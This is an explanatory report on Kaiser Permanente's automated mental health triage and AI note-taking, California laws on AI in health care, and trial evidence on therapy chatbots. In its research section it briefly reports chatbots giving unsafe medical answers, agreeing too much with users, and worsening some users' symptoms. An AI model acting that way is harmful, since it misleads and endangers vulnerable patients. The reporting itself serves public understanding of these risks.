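The e-visit may work by fixed rules. For example, Kaiser could offer apps to patients who score below 5, Meru Health to those who score from 5 to 14, and a choice between Two Chairs and its own therapists to anyone above that. This hypothetical rule would reproduce all four results in the table, and a clerk could apply it by hand. Most people would not call it AI, because the software doesn't learn and follows only rules its designers wrote in advance.

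An automated tool that follows a simple rule would still be doing triage in the ordinary sense, because it would sort patients by how ill they seem and what care they should get. It could also do as much harm as a more complicated tool if it missed someone who needed urgent help.

Kaiser could therefore be right that the e-visit doesn't use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and the union could also be right that an algorithm now does work that therapists used to do. Sophia Mendoza, the union's president, told Becker's that the system breaks the law "whether or not it technically employs AI". Whether the e-visit counts as AI may matter less to regulators than to the public, since the state law on how health plans use AI also covers algorithms and other software.

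Kaiser also claims that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions, which is more doubtful. The first page of the e-visit warns patients that "treatment decisions are based on your answers", and Kaiser has not explained at what point a clinician makes those decisions, if one does. Kaiser could say that the e-visit only suggests options and that patients are free to call instead.

Kaiser has confirmed only that it uses AI to record sessions, and it denies using AI to screen patients. Becker's Behavioral Health reported that Kaiser had admitted to AI screening, but that appears to be a misreading of a statement by NUHW.

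### What clinicians say has gone wrong

*Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) includes an account from Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Kaiser's psychiatry department in Walnut Creek. She said she joined a team of nine just over three years ago and is now one of three. She takes almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day, and said as many as a third are from patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. Some tell her they have been "sent all over the place".

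Khalsa had also told KQED in March that her team had shrunk by two-thirds (*Northern California Kaiser therapists hold 1-day strike over AI, patient care concerns*). The two reports agree, but both rely on her. Her account doesn't necessarily contradict Kaiser's statement that it has never laid off mental health clinicians in the region, because her colleagues may have quit or moved to other jobs. Her callers are also probably not typical. Operators and the e-visit now handle most new patients, so more of the people who reach her may be those the other routes failed.

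Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland therapist who testified before the supervisors, told CalMatters she typically sees patients about two weeks after triage, and that their symptoms have become much more serious. She blamed "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator", though she apparently can't tell which of these sent her a given patient. She also said people with depression often play down their symptoms, which is a plausible reason to expect errors from any system that takes answers at face value.

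The most detailed case is in the 2025 complaint. A patient called Kaiser about a week after attempting suicide by overdose. The operator asked whether the patient had had thoughts of self-harm in the last five days, and the patient said no. The operator booked a routine appointment for more than a week later. Within minutes of the start of that appointment, the therapist placed the patient on an involuntary psychiatric hold, and the patient went to the hospital by ambulance.

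This account comes from a form the therapist filed at the time and a later interview with the union, so it is better evidence than a general complaint. A triage clinician might have got the same first answer but could have asked about past suicide attempts. The case is also partly an argument for a better script, since Kaiser could add that question without bringing back the old triage teams.

Therapists reported more than 70 cases of faulty triage between January and July 2025, according to the union. In some, operators missed an addiction, so the patient waited for a therapy appointment only to be referred elsewhere. In others, operators sent severely ill patients to outside companies, which sent them back to Kaiser. Therapists also said some callers mistook operators, whose title is "Mental Health Representative", for therapists and described traumatic experiences to people with no training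 to respond.

These reports are not enough to calculate an error rate. The union says thousands of patients go through the system each week, so 70 cases in half a year would be a tiny share. But therapists presumably reported only some of the errors they saw, and they never met the patients who gave up. The union has no comparable count for the old system, in which therapists must also have made mistakes.

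### AI note-taking

Kaiser's note-taking software comes from Abridge, a company in Pittsburgh. Kaiser Permanente (2024) announced that it was making the tool available to all its clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente rolls out Abridge's gen AI clinical tech across 40-hospital system*, the patient must consent before the software turns the conversation into a draft of the clinical note, which the clinician reviews before adding it to the patient's record.

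The software is generative AI because it writes new text from the audio. It does not choose the treatment, but an error that the therapist overlooks in the note could still affect a patient's care if the next clinician relies on it.

The tool records entire mental health care sessions, according to American Community Media's *Your Medical Provider Might Be Recording Your Mental Health Care Visits*. Several providers said the consent process leaves out explanations patients should have. KQED reported that clinicians also worry about where the recordings go and how long they are kept.

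Kaiser says Abridge encrypts the data and complies with state and federal privacy law. Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe said Abridge does not train its AI models on Kaiser's patient data, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. These assurances don't cover how long recordings are kept or who can listen to them. Kaiser's mental health workers say it won't disclose how it uses or shares the data. When nurses raised concerns about other software, Staupe said Kaiser does not share specifics about its internal technology "for security and operational reasons", according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026).

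Therapists have more reason than most doctors to worry about recordings. Leanna Fortunato of the American Psychological Association told Proof News that therapists are concerned about how sensitive the information is and how much of it patients reveal in nearly an hour. But not every Kaiser therapist objects. Lisa Whelan, a clinical social worker at a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, told Proof News that she had found some upsides.

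The therapist is the main safeguard against errors in the notes, and checking a draft takes time. Therapists would presumably do this during their hours for work outside appointments, and Kaiser's contract proposals would slightly reduce those hours.

KQED's April Dembosky reported that Kaiser is keen on the software because it could free clinicians to see more patients in a day. If it does, Kaiser could treat the same number of patients with fewer therapists, even though the software doesn't provide treatment itself. The Southern California clause might not prevent this, because a tool that drafts a therapist's notes assists the therapist.

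## May a California health plan use AI in place of a therapist?

California has no outright ban on AI therapy. But on September 30, 2026, four weeks after San Francisco's vote, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that forbids clinics and medical groups from letting AI independently do clinical work that requires a professional license. The law will make it hard for Kaiser's own clinics to treat patients with AI alone. It does not name health plans, so it is less clear whether a plan could send patients to an outside company's chatbot. The same day, Newsom vetoed a bill on AI in therapy that the NUHW had co-sponsored.

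These are the main state measures (SB means Senate Bill and AB means Assembly Bill):

| Measure | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | Health plans' decisions on whether care is medically necessary | In force since January 2025 |
| AB 3030 | Messages to patients written by generative AI | In force since January 2025 |
| AB 489 | AI that appears to hold a health care license | In force since January 2026 |
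| AB 1979 | AI that does licensed clinical work | Signed September 2026, probably in force from January 2027 |
| SB 947 and SB 951 | Automated dismissals, and notices of mass layoffs caused by AI | Signed September 2026 |
| SB 903 | AI in psychotherapy and mental health triage | Vetoed September 2026 |

The earlier hypothetical case is a useful test of these laws. In it, Kaiser has new patients with mild anxiety use an outside company's chatbot for eight weeks, and they see a therapist only if they don't improve.

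### Clinical work that requires a license

AB 1979 comes closest to answering the question. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. They may not use AI to:

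- independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people
- direct or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function.

They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers can still use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care.

The law does not list the reserved functions. In California, treating a mental disorder with psychotherapy generally requires a license, so a clinic probably could not leave that treatment to a chatbot. Kaiser might argue that the chatbot is self-help that teaches relaxation and better sleep, but that argument would be weak if Kaiser had identified the patients as having anxiety and given them the chatbot as treatment.

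Kaiser would have a better argument if a therapist supervised the chatbot, because the AI might then not be working "independently", a word AB 1979 doesn't define. AB 1979 also doesn't limit how many patients one therapist may supervise, so a clinic might be able to comply with far fewer therapists than it has now.

The other uncertainty is which part of Kaiser offers the chatbot. AB 1979 covers Kaiser's hospitals and clinics, and presumably The Permanente Medical Group as a group practice. But Kaiser's health plan could sign the contract with the chatbot company, and that company might not be a clinic or a group practice either. The ordinary laws against practicing therapy without a license could still apply to the company.

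The ban on AI that instructs unlicensed staff is relevant to Kaiser's telephone operators because state law reserves telephone triage for qualified health professionals. If Kaiser used AI to tell the operators what to do with each caller, it would probably be breaking the new law. A fixed script or a questionnaire with set cutoffs arguably isn't AI, since California's definition requires a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Whether the e-visit uses AI could therefore determine whether it violates AB 1979, though it matters little under the triage rule.

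AB 1979 leaves note-taking mostly alone. It exempts automated documentation that does not involve professional judgment.

The California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) that AI tools assist clinicians and improve care when clinicians remain "at the forefront". An earlier version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), would have required providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision-support software. The final law doesn't include this requirement. It protects a clinician's ability to disagree with the software, but this is of limited use to a clinician who has little time to check the output.

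### Decisions about coverage

SB 1120 governs a health plan's review of requests for care, not the use of AI in place of a therapist. The bill amended the law on health plans so that a plan cannot leave decisions on these requests to software (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1120*, 2024). Brown and Grimm (2025) explain in *Healthcare AI 2025* that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary. The law appears to apply to reviews before, during and after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

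Whether SB 1120 would affect the chatbot depends on how much choice patients have. If Kaiser only recommends the chatbot and a patient can book a therapist instead, Kaiser has not refused anything. If a patient's doctor requests therapy and Kaiser's software requires the patient to try the chatbot first, the software has arguably delayed or changed the patient's care. Kaiser could solve that problem by having a qualified professional make the decision. It could also argue that starting with a chatbot is part of its model of care, so it was not reviewing a request.

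The requirement that Kaiser offer a first appointment within ten business days may be a bigger obstacle, although it has nothing to do with AI. A session with a chatbot is unlikely to count as that appointment. An eight-week wait would therefore be too long unless a qualified provider had decided that it was safe for the patient. Kaiser could still offer the chatbot to patients in the days before their first appointment.

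### What patients must be told

The two disclosure laws would allow the chatbot as long as patients knew what it was.

AB 3030 applies when a clinic, medical group or similar provider uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires the provider to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay on the screen throughout, according to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024).

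A provider needs no disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) lists messages about scheduling or billing as exempt too. AB 3030 also wouldn't affect an AI-drafted session note that stays in the patient's record, or an e-visit that shows only prewritten text.

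California already prohibited people from using words that falsely imply a health care license. AB 489, a 2025 law, extends that prohibition to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers both advertising and what the product tells users, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). Kaiser could not present the chatbot as a psychologist or a licensed therapist, but could call it a wellness guide.

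Another law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law would apply to the hypothetical chatbot only if the product counted as a companion chatbot and Kaiser offered it to minors.

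### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 903 would have explicitly addressed therapy. Its sponsors were the NUHW and the state associations of marriage and family therapists, psychologists and behavioral health providers, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted AI to be a tool for professionals but said in a release from his office that "it cannot be the professional itself".

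LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate passed it 40 to 0. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but rarely does.

The final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026). It would have affected all three kinds of tool in this dispute:

- **Chatbots.** AI could not have held therapeutic conversations without a licensed professional's review and approval, unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the product for that use and it complied with federal privacy law.
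- **Triage.** AI could have given patients a standard questionnaire, added up the score and sent it to a licensed professional. It could not have used the score to decide how urgently patients needed care or what kind.
- **Note-taking.** Providers would have needed a patient's specific consent to record or transcribe a session with AI. Accepting general terms of use would not have counted, and a patient who refused would have kept all rights to care.

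The triage provision nearly describes Kaiser's e-visit, which offers different care depending on the patient's scores. But SB 903 used the same definition of AI as AB 1979, so Kaiser could still have argued that a questionnaire with fixed rules didn't meet that definition.

The bill would also have made employers responsible for the AI they require therapists to use. A therapist would not have faced discipline for a software fault that only the employer could control. Without that provision, therapists have more reason to want the Southern California promise that new technology will not jeopardize their licenses.

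Patients still have some say over recording after the veto, because California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. SB 903 would have set a higher standard for that consent.

Even SB 903 would not have guaranteed therapists' jobs. Kaiser could still have offered patients an FDA-cleared chatbot as a first step, as long as a licensed professional approved each referral.

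### Illinois and the FDA

Illinois restricts AI therapy more directly. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, whose title Padilla's bill copied, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and for support such as keeping records, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. They must also review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

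Kaiser could not offer the hypothetical chatbot as therapy in Illinois, even with a therapist supervising it. The company might still offer a general wellness app, because the Illinois law does not apply to self-help material that is not presented as therapy. The distinction would depend partly on what Kaiser promised patients, as it does under federal law.

The FDA generally regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. The maker usually needs the agency's authorization before selling it and has to submit evidence that it is safe and effective. The evidence required depends on the risk and on whether a similar product is already on the market. Software that only promotes general wellness usually needs no authorization. A company that says its chatbot treats anxiety disorder therefore faces much stricter rules than one that says its chatbot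 helps with everyday stress.

These duties fall mainly on the maker, not on a health plan that offers the product. The FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI product to treat mental illness when its advisers discussed the technology's use in mental health in November 2025.

Unlike the vetoed bill, AB 1979 has no exception for products that the FDA has cleared, so a California clinic using one would still have to make sure that the AI did not do licensed work independently.

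### Could the federal government override these laws?

Congress could override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

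The disagreement continued while Newsom decided which bills to sign. WilmerHale reported that executives of the leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation.

A future federal law could invalidate AB 1979 but leave much of the other California law on this question in place. The rules on waiting times, telephone triage and professional licenses are not specific to AI, so Congress would have to write a very broad law to remove them.

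### What the law leaves to the contract

None of these measures requires Kaiser to employ a particular number of therapists. The two new laws on AI and jobs don't either.

SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It regulates how an employer chooses whom to dismiss, so a manager could still decide to eliminate jobs because a chatbot had taken over the work.

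SB 951 is closer to the union's concern. It requires employers to disclose in the advance notice California already requires for mass layoffs when AI wholly or substantially caused the layoff by replacing or automating jobs. Such a notice could help the union under a clause like the one in Southern California, because its main difficulty would be proving that Kaiser used technology to replace therapists. But the existing notice law generally applies to layoffs of at least 50 people, so Kaiser would not have to give notice if it closed five positions at one clinic or left jobs vacant when therapists quit.

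State law would limit what Kaiser could do with the "sole discretion" it wants, since a labor contract cannot authorize a clinic to break the law. From 2027, the law makes it much less likely that Kaiser will run a clinic where AI treats patients with no clinician involved. Kaiser could still legally have one therapist supervise chatbots treating many patients, use note-taking software so that each therapist sees more people, or send patients to human therapists at outside companies. Each of these could reduce the number of therapists Kaiser employs.

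A contract could cap the number of patients a therapist supervises, protect the time therapists need to check AI drafts, and forbid layoffs that result from AI or outside referrals.

A promise in the contract would also give the union its own way to enforce it. Under AB 1979, licensing boards decide whether to act, and the state's medical boards handle violations by physicians. The union can complain to a board but cannot make it investigate. If Kaiser broke the promise, the union could file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator.

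## What does research show about AI therapy, automated triage and note-taking?

Therapy chatbots reduce symptoms of depression slightly on average, but recent trials don't show that they work as well as individual sessions with a therapist. Automated intake has had promising results in England's health service, where a chatbot collects information for clinicians. AI note-taking seems to make doctors' work less tiring, though it may not save them much time.

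Good results for one of these uses are not evidence for another. Kaiser could have excellent note-taking software and a poor triage questionnaire.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built a chatbot called Therabot and tested it in the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 as *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

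Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives these average reductions among Therabot users:

- 51 percent in symptoms of depression
- 31 percent in symptoms of anxiety
- 19 percent in concerns about body image and weight.

All three groups improved more than the people on the waiting list. But the percentages are Therabot users' total change, without subtracting the change in the waiting-list group. Some users would have got better anyway, so the chatbot's effect was probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

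Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, said the results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so he was comparing his participants with patients in other studies.

A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no treatment. But state law entitles Kaiser's members to a first appointment within ten business days, so for them it is more useful to know whether a chatbot does as well as a therapist.

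Staff also monitored Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. There was about one safety intervention for every seven users, although one person may have needed several. At the same rate, a health plan that gave the chatbot to 10,000 patients would have to intervene about 1,400 times in two months. Michael Heinz, who led the study with Jacobson, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

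### Trials against human treatment

A larger trial did compare a chatbot with human therapists. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The same team's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* seems to describe the same trial with 995 students, so the two papers probably count as one piece of evidence.

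Kai did better than group therapy at reducing anxiety. On the GAD-7, the 0-to-21-point anxiety questionnaire used in Kaiser's e-visit, the average score of Kai users fell from 7.2 to 6.3. The average rose from about 7.5 to about 8.7 both in group therapy and on the waiting list, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The result does not show that a chatbot can match an effective treatment, because group therapy had no apparent effect on anxiety in this study.

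For depression, Kai did better than the waiting list, but its small advantage over group therapy was not statistically significant. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress changed about equally in all three groups.

HCPLive reported that among students who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9 percent of Kai users fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4 percent in group therapy. The threshold is 10 points, so a student whose score fell by only one point, from 10 to 9, would count.

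Anat Shoshani, the lead researcher, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The students rated their own symptoms, and about 35 percent of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The researchers thought Kai was best suited to early help or use alongside other treatment.

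The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* cites an older trial in which four weeks of using the chatbot Woebot reduced depression about as well as clinician-led group therapy. But the trial's report gave no effect size.

### One therapist, many AI drafts

A Swedish trial may be the most relevant to Kaiser because it tested AI under a psychologist's supervision, which California's AB 1979 might allow.

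*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a study in which adults took a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Most participants also received written feedback about once a week, either from a therapist or from an OpenAI model whose messages a licensed psychologist checked before they went out. The researchers told half of each group the truth about who wrote their feedback and misled the other half. Of two more groups, one took the course without feedback and the other went on a waiting list.

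People with AI feedback ended the course 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety than people with human feedback, after statistical adjustment. This is a tiny difference, with an effect size of 0.10. (An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread of scores. Researchers generally call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.)

But the trial was too small to establish that AI feedback was as good as therapists' feedback. The researchers had decided in advance that a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points would matter, and their data are consistent with a disadvantage as large as 5.91. They stopped early with 263 of a planned 480 participants, and only 96 of the 176 people who got feedback completed the final questionnaire. Ten of the 13 human therapists were students in their last term of clinical training, so the trial doesn't show how AI compares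 with experienced therapists.

The self-help group, which took the course without feedback, improved about as much as people who got feedback. The group was small, but the trial gives little evidence that feedback from anyone helped. People on the waiting list hardly changed, and the treated groups did far better, with an effect size of 1.23. An online course alone can look very good compared with a waiting list, so the Therabot results should be read with caution.

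The psychologist approved every AI draft without changing a word. The drafts may all have been good, but this also shows how supervision could become a formality. An employer might conclude from such a record that one psychologist could approve drafts for hundreds of patients.

### Does generative AI add anything?

Two trials compared a therapy chatbot with a cheaper alternative, and in neither did the chatbot reduce symptoms more.

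McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested an app from Limbic, the British company where several of them work. They gave 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either the app or a digital workbook with the same exercises for six weeks. The app group opened the app 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but both groups' symptoms improved by about the same amount. App users who chose its guided sessions did better on anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

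Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a specialized therapy chatbot, ChatMind, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in a three-week pilot of 147 participants. Both chatbots reduced depression more than no treatment did, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT on the main questionnaire. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety. Only 39 percent of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group. Some participants came from another wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so they were probably more comfortable with such products than most patients.

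A third study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company. On average, depression fell by an effect size of 0.93 within ten weeks and anxiety by 0.79, but 57 percent of the participants belonged to a group that did not respond. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the chatbot.

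### What do the trials add up to?

Four recent reviews pooled results from several trials. The largest, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covered 20 trials of generative AI, according to *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026). The others are *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* and a review of trials with university students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*.

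The table gives effect sizes, with the range of plausible values in brackets. A negative number means chatbot users had fewer symptoms than the comparison group, and a range that includes zero means the chatbots may have had no effect.

| Chatbots reviewed | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| CBT chatbots | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
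| Chatbots for depression | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | – |
| Chatbots for students, against weak or no treatment | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |

The reviews suggest a small to moderate benefit for depression, but the finding is not secure. A stricter calculation in the first review also produced a range that included zero. That review rated 14 of its 20 trials at high risk of bias and found few that followed people for more than three months.

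The evidence that chatbots help with anxiety is weaker and less consistent than the evidence for depression. Only the students' review found a clear benefit, based on four comparisons with weak or no treatment. In trials that compared one conversational program with another, the reviewers found no reliable advantage for depression or anxiety. This is a problem for the hypothetical plan in which Kaiser starts patients with mild anxiety on a chatbot.

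Longer use may not help either. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

One possible explanation comes from a study in which psychologists scored a chatbot on a scale designed for human therapists (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). The chatbot did well on empathy but had trouble adapting CBT techniques to the user. A user might therefore feel understood without getting the part of the treatment that reduces symptoms.

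Newer models may do better. The Limbic trial took place in summer 2024, and Kuta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is several generations old. But a health plan that used a newer model for that reason would be relying on a prediction, not trial results.

### How safe are the chatbots?

The trials reported few injuries or crises. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that 4 of 336 chatbot users and 5 of 331 people in group therapy in the Kai trial had a minor, temporary increase in distress, and that no one had a serious adverse event. McFadyen and colleagues found no difference in adverse events between the app and the workbook.

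These results apply mainly to people at low risk, because the researchers excluded many of the patients most likely to come to harm. The Therabot trial's registration, in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, lists that trial's exclusions.

| Tool | Whom the researchers excluded | What happened in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | People in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | The app offered a button to call 911 or a crisis line, and staff could step in |
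| Kai | People with a severe psychiatric disorder or already in therapy | Software flagged possible danger for licensed clinicians to review |
| Limbic's app | People who said they might harm themselves or others, drank heavily or often used drugs | The app directed users to crisis services |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | People in psychiatric treatment | ChatMind directed users to helplines, and ChatGPT relied on its built-in safeguards |
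| AI feedback in Sweden | People with a significant suicide risk, a recent suicide attempt or severe depression | A psychologist read every AI message before it went out |

Excluding these people was reasonable in an early trial, but it limits what a health plan can conclude from the results. A plan would first have to identify similar patients and keep them from using the chatbot, so the safety of AI therapy depends partly on how well triage works.

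Even careful screening at the start is not enough, because a patient who is safe then may not be safe eight weeks later. The Swedish researchers excluded people at significant risk of suicide, yet 11 participants, about one in ten of those who answered the question, reported suicidal thoughts at the end. The researchers recorded no serious harm from the treatment.

Outside the trials, it is unclear how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania. Psychiatric News refers to numerous reports of AI triggering or worsening symptoms of mental illness, but calculating a rate would also require counting the people who use chatbots safely. In August 2026, Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). They concluded that it remains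 unclear how often chatbots make false statements, show bias or agree too much with users, and how this behavior affects users.

SmarterArticles also describes a study that does give error rates, though for general medical questions. Rachel Draelos and colleagues published it in February 2026, after having 16 physicians grade 888 answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama. Claude did best, with 5 percent of its answers unsafe, compared with 13.5 percent of GPT-4o's. Llama had the most problematic answers, at 43.2 percent. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, so the results don't show how these models would respond to somebody who was suicidal or manic.

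Longer conversations may be riskier than single questions. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a July 2026 review, cites tests in which leading models had substantial gaps in safety and consistency, especially when they had to follow up over several turns, which is most of what therapy involves.

### Automated triage in England

The best-known research on automated intake concerns Limbic Access, a chatbot from the company that made the therapy app. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses it in some Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression. Patients can refer themselves without seeing a doctor first.

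Limbic Access asks for contact details and symptoms and attaches the answers to the patient's referral. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* summarizes a study by Rollwage and colleagues, who compared patients who used the chatbot with patients who went through the usual process. The chatbot's users:

- waited less time for an assessment and for treatment
- were less likely to drop out
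- were more likely to recover.

*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* was an observational study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot. People who are comfortable with a chatbot may be younger or less ill than others, and services that buy one may be better organized. Some of the researchers also developed the chatbot and put it on the market. The results are still encouraging because they come from routine care rather than from volunteers in a short trial.

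They don't transfer easily to Kaiser's e-visit, which works differently. The table draws on that study and on *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*.

| | Limbic Access | Kaiser's e-visit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine on depression, seven on anxiety, others on daily functioning, and further screening questions | Eight on depression and seven on anxiety |
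| Suicidal thoughts | Included in the depression questions | Left out, with a notice telling these patients to call |
| Response to acute risk | Directs the patient to emergency services and alerts the clinic | Relies on the patient to call |
| Use of the answers | Gives clinicians a report for the patient's assessment | Shows the patient a recommendation within seconds |
| Technology | Machine learning that infers likely diagnoses | Possibly fixed rules based on scores |

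The English tool apparently uses more AI than Kaiser's but involves clinicians earlier. A person could therefore object to Kaiser's system without objecting to AI in triage. The bill Newsom vetoed would have made a similar distinction.

Shorter waits and better recovery also don't show how often a tool misses somebody in danger. Researchers could measure that by having a clinician interview a random sample of patients soon after the automated intake and comparing the two assessments. Kaiser could run such a study on its own callers and e-visit users. Without one, the evidence on Kaiser's system is mostly the union's four test results and the clinicians' reports the union has collected.

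### Can a questionnaire detect mania or danger?

Some questionnaires can help detect mania or danger, although critics of automated triage argue that a questionnaire cannot. The Therabot researchers used a standard one, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, to decide whom to exclude. The Swedish researchers learned from another questionnaire that 11 of their participants had suicidal thoughts. Screening questionnaires for bipolar disorder ask about periods of unusual energy, little need for sleep and reckless behavior.

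The criticism applies much more strongly to Kaiser's e-visit, which has no question about self-harm or mania. A person with bipolar disorder who is depressed that week could get the same score as someone with ordinary depression, and Kaiser might refer both to the same outside therapist. The therapist might recognize the disorder, but not before the first appointment.

Kaiser's advice to call the clinic about extreme mood changes works only if patients recognize the problem, and people in a manic episode often feel well.

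Better questions would fix part of this, but they would not help with patients who hide their symptoms or misunderstand a question. A clinician may catch some of these cases. None of the studies above directly compares how well the two methods detect mania, so it is uncertain how much less safe triage became when Kaiser replaced its clinicians.

### AI note-taking

In randomized trials with doctors, the clearest benefit of AI note-taking is that it makes their work less tiring. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review from August 2026, describes a trial by Lukac and colleagues with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. The physicians used one of two commercial products, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or wrote notes as usual. Both products significantly reduced how demanding the physicians found their work, and work exhaustion also fell.

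The time saved is less certain. Published results vary widely:

- **A randomized trial at an academic medical center** found that time spent on notes fell by about 9.5 percent, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. This may be the trial by Lukac and colleagues.
- **A simulation in primary care** found a reduction of 69 percent, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. But the visits as a whole were not significantly shorter.
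- **A study at several sites** found only modest savings, along with a modest increase in the number of visits per week, according to *Beyond Time Saved*.

If a therapist writes eight notes a day and spends ten minutes on each, a saving of 9.5 percent would free less than eight minutes a day, while a saving of 69 percent would free about 55 minutes, enough for another patient. The smaller figure is more credible because it comes from real practice, and it suggests that note-taking software alone would not let Kaiser employ many fewer therapists. But visits increased at several sites, which suggests that employers may use even small savings to schedule more patients.

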